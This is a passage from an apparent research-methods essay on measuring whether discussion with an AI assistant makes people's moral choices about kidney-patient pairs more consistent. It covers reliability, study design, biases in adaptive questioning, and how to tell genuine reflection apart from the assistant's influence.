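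Subtracting one score from another usually lowers reliability further. Hedge and colleagues asked students which way an arrow pointed while other arrows pointed the same or the opposite way. In one group, the reliability of response times was 0.74 with matching arrows and 0.66 with conflicting ones, but the difference between the two times had a reliability of only 0.40. A participant's improvement after talking to a chatbot is also a difference between two scores, so a ranking of who improved most deserves little trust.

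The paradox may explain why GARP scores are unreliable for individuals. Nitsch and colleagues found this unreliability in eight data sets with more than 1,600 people in total. Predicting a person's second score from their first produced about twice the error of guessing the population average. Letting participants revise some of their choices did not make the scores more reliable, which suggests that careless mistakes were not the main cause.

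Some researchers conclude that unreliable scores only matter for studies of individuals. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, explain why this is wrong. When researchers assign people to groups at random, measurement error does not bias the raw difference between the groups' averages. But it adds to the spread of scores, so the standardized difference shrinks:

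observed effect = true effect × √(intraclass correlation).

With an intraclass correlation of 0.25, a true effect of half a standard deviation is measured as a quarter of a standard deviation. The total sample needed for an 80% chance of detecting it rises from about 125 participants to about 500. Researchers should therefore report the raw difference in percentage points and account for the score's reliability when choosing a sample size.

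Better statistics do not dependably fix low reliability. *Do modeling choices matter for the reliability of individual difference measures* (2025) tested more elaborate models of tasks like Stroop and found that they improved reliability in only one of four data sets. *Upfront design beats post hoc reliability fixes* (2026) argues that reliability depends on the number of trials per person and how informative each trial is. More items seem to help. According to *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, researchers have measured 11 common biases only with single questions, whereas scores that combine several questions usually reach the conventional standard of 0.70 for internal consistency.

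### A design for testing AI-assisted reflection

A study of AI-assisted reflection could randomly assign 400 people to two groups and test them in three sessions. In the first session, everyone answers without help. A week later, one group discusses some of the items with an assistant, while the control group spends the same amount of time thinking about those items with written prompts. Both groups then answer alone. In the third session, at least four weeks later, everyone answers alone again. The gap needs to be that long because the persuasive effects of a short chat can last two weeks.

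The control group is essential because people's answers change without any AI. In two of their studies, Nitsch and colleagues saw average consistency rise from the first measurement to the second, although the rise was statistically significant only in the larger study. People may also simplify their decisions over time, as some did in the repeated kidney choices. To measure this, Keswani and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each of eight features and calculated the entropy of these weights,

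−Σ p ln p,

where p is a feature's share of the total weight. Entropy is 0 if one feature decides everything and about 2.1 if all eight count equally. It fell over the sessions among participants with above-average response stability, but showed no clear fall among those who were less stable in both their answers and their estimated weights.

The items could be pairs of kidney patients. Ten patients are divided into two sets of five, and pairing the patients within each set gives ten pairs per set, or 20 in all. In every session, participants judge each pair twice in identical words and once reworded, with other items in between. These 60 choices match the number per session in the kidney studies and are enough to score retests, rewording and transitivity. Ten matching questions and a scope question at three amounts cover the remaining measures except GARP, which needs a separate block of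 about 20 questions.

Adding more measures could tire participants. In one of Nitsch and colleagues' studies, 10 of 148 participants said they were very tired after the first block of questions, and 29 said so after the second.

The assistant discusses one set of patients and never sees the other. This held-out set shows whether any improvement extends to cases the assistant said nothing about. The two sets should be equally hard, because close calls produce more flips. Keswani and colleagues define the difficulty of a pair for a given participant as

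−|score(A) − score(B)|,

with weights estimated from that participant's other choices. The maximum is 0, when the two patients have equal priority scores. Researchers can use pilot data to match the sets on this measure, then choose at random which set each participant discusses, so that any remaining difference cancels out.

Studies need to repeat questions both within and between sessions, because immediate repeats can make people look more consistent than they are. In *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control*, participants chose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later. Matching questions had the best reliability on an immediate retest but no clear advantage after a month. Participants may have remembered how they had answered and used the same strategy again on the immediate retest.

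Researchers should decide on their analysis before they collect data. Seven measures, two sets of patients and two later sessions allow 28 comparisons between the groups. If the assistant had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 76% chance of at least one statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. One comparison should therefore be the main test, and a good candidate is the flip rate within the final session on the patients the assistant never discussed. With 200 people per group and ten pairs of these patients, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about four points.

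The plan should also say whom the researchers will exclude. Removing people who fail a consistency test automatically raises the average score, and it biases the comparison between groups if more people fail in one than in the other. It is safer to exclude people only for failing attention checks in the first session, before the groups differ.

### Adaptive questions

When a participant answers sixty fixed choices, many of the answers are predictable. Active learning reduces the number of questions by updating a model of the participant after every answer and using it to select the next comparison, one that should be especially informative. One common method picks the two patients whose priority scores are closest, because the participant's choice between them is hardest for the model to predict.

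This is an efficient way to learn someone's priorities, but it gives participants many close choices. In the Bradley-Terry model, a participant errs on 10% of answers when two patients' scores differ by 2.2, and gives the same answer twice 82% of the time. When the scores differ by only 0.4, they err on 40% of answers and give the same answer twice 52% of the time, barely above chance. If the program finds closer pairs in the second session than in the first, the participant will seem to have become less consistent even if their values haven't changed.

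Two experiments show how large this effect can be. Both adjusted the options until participants were close to indifferent, then repeated a choice from late in the process. Participants made the same choice 70.8% of the time in *Experience and rationality under risk* and 76% of the time in *Ambiguity preferences for health*. But in the health experiment, the values the procedure arrived at were very stable, correlating at 0.92 or higher when the researchers measured them again. Participants' choices flipped because the questions were so hard.

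Adaptive questions distort transitivity scores in the opposite direction. A program can rank seven patients with at most 13 comparisons instead of 21 by skipping every pair whose order follows from earlier answers. Only the skipped pairs could have completed a cycle, so even a respondent who answers at random will appear perfectly transitive.

Participants' errors also influence which questions they get. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) examines a market research method that asks people how strongly they prefer one product to another, and looks for pairs they should value about equally. A pair can look balanced partly because of errors in earlier answers, so the method tends to select pairs that are less balanced than they seem. In a simulation with 1,000 identical customers, a feature worth 10 points came out at 11.8 (18% too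 high), and one worth 100 came out at 111.6 (12% too high). The difference between these percentages slightly distorts the trade-off between the two features.

*Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* replies that this bias does not matter if researchers estimate the values from the likelihood, the probability of the observed answers under each possible set of values. But this argument is about estimating what people value, so it does not help a researcher who only counts flips.

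A further problem arises when participants change their minds during a study. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated participants whose priorities changed partway through up to 50 comparisons, and compared random questions with two adaptive methods. When participants started with five features and considered only the most important one after ten comparisons, the better adaptive method overtook random questions within about ten more. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse. They were still choosing questions based on answers that reflected the old priorities.

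The type of noise also mattered. The better adaptive method kept its advantage when simulated participants had fixed priorities but made errors in applying them, and mostly lost it when the priorities varied from one question to the next. Keswani and colleagues measured how well each method predicted new choices, not how consistent the participants appeared. Still, the result is a warning for studies of reflection, which give people a reason to change their priorities.

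Researchers can still use adaptive questions to estimate what participants value, as long as they score consistency on a separate set of fixed items. The program that chooses the adaptive questions should also start over after the conversation, so that answers given before it do not determine the questions asked after it.

### Reading the results

The same rise in consistency can come from better reflection, from the assistant's influence or from a simpler way of deciding. The other results help to tell these apart:

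| Result compared with the control group | Better reflection | Influence | Simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and cycles, discussed patients | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Flips and cycles, held-out patients | Fewer | Little change | Fewer |
| Entropy of feature weights | Little change | Little change | Lower |
| Direction in which answers move | Varies between people | Towards the assistant's advice | Towards one feature |
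| Final session, without the assistant | Improvement lasts | Improvement often fades | Improvement may last |

If both groups improve equally, practice is the likeliest explanation.

Some results will be ambiguous, because an assistant that persuades people to adopt a general principle, such as putting waiting time first, will also affect their answers about held-out patients. The direction of change is then the better clue to the assistant's influence, especially if the researchers instruct different versions of the assistant to favour different principles. If people's answers follow whichever principle their version favoured, the assistant has influenced them.

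Some people use fewer features because they have worked out what matters to them, so lower entropy is not always a bad sign. Extreme items, like those used to check the age rule, can help show whether a person has done this.

Good reflection could temporarily lower a consistency score. A participant who notices for the first time that dependents matter has another factor to weigh, so more of the choices are close. If flips increase in the second session and fall below the control group's level by the third, participants may have been working out a new view.

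The third session also shows how many of the answers that changed after the conversation changed back. If the changes were only random errors, about half should reverse, as in any retest. A larger share suggests that the assistant's influence wore off.
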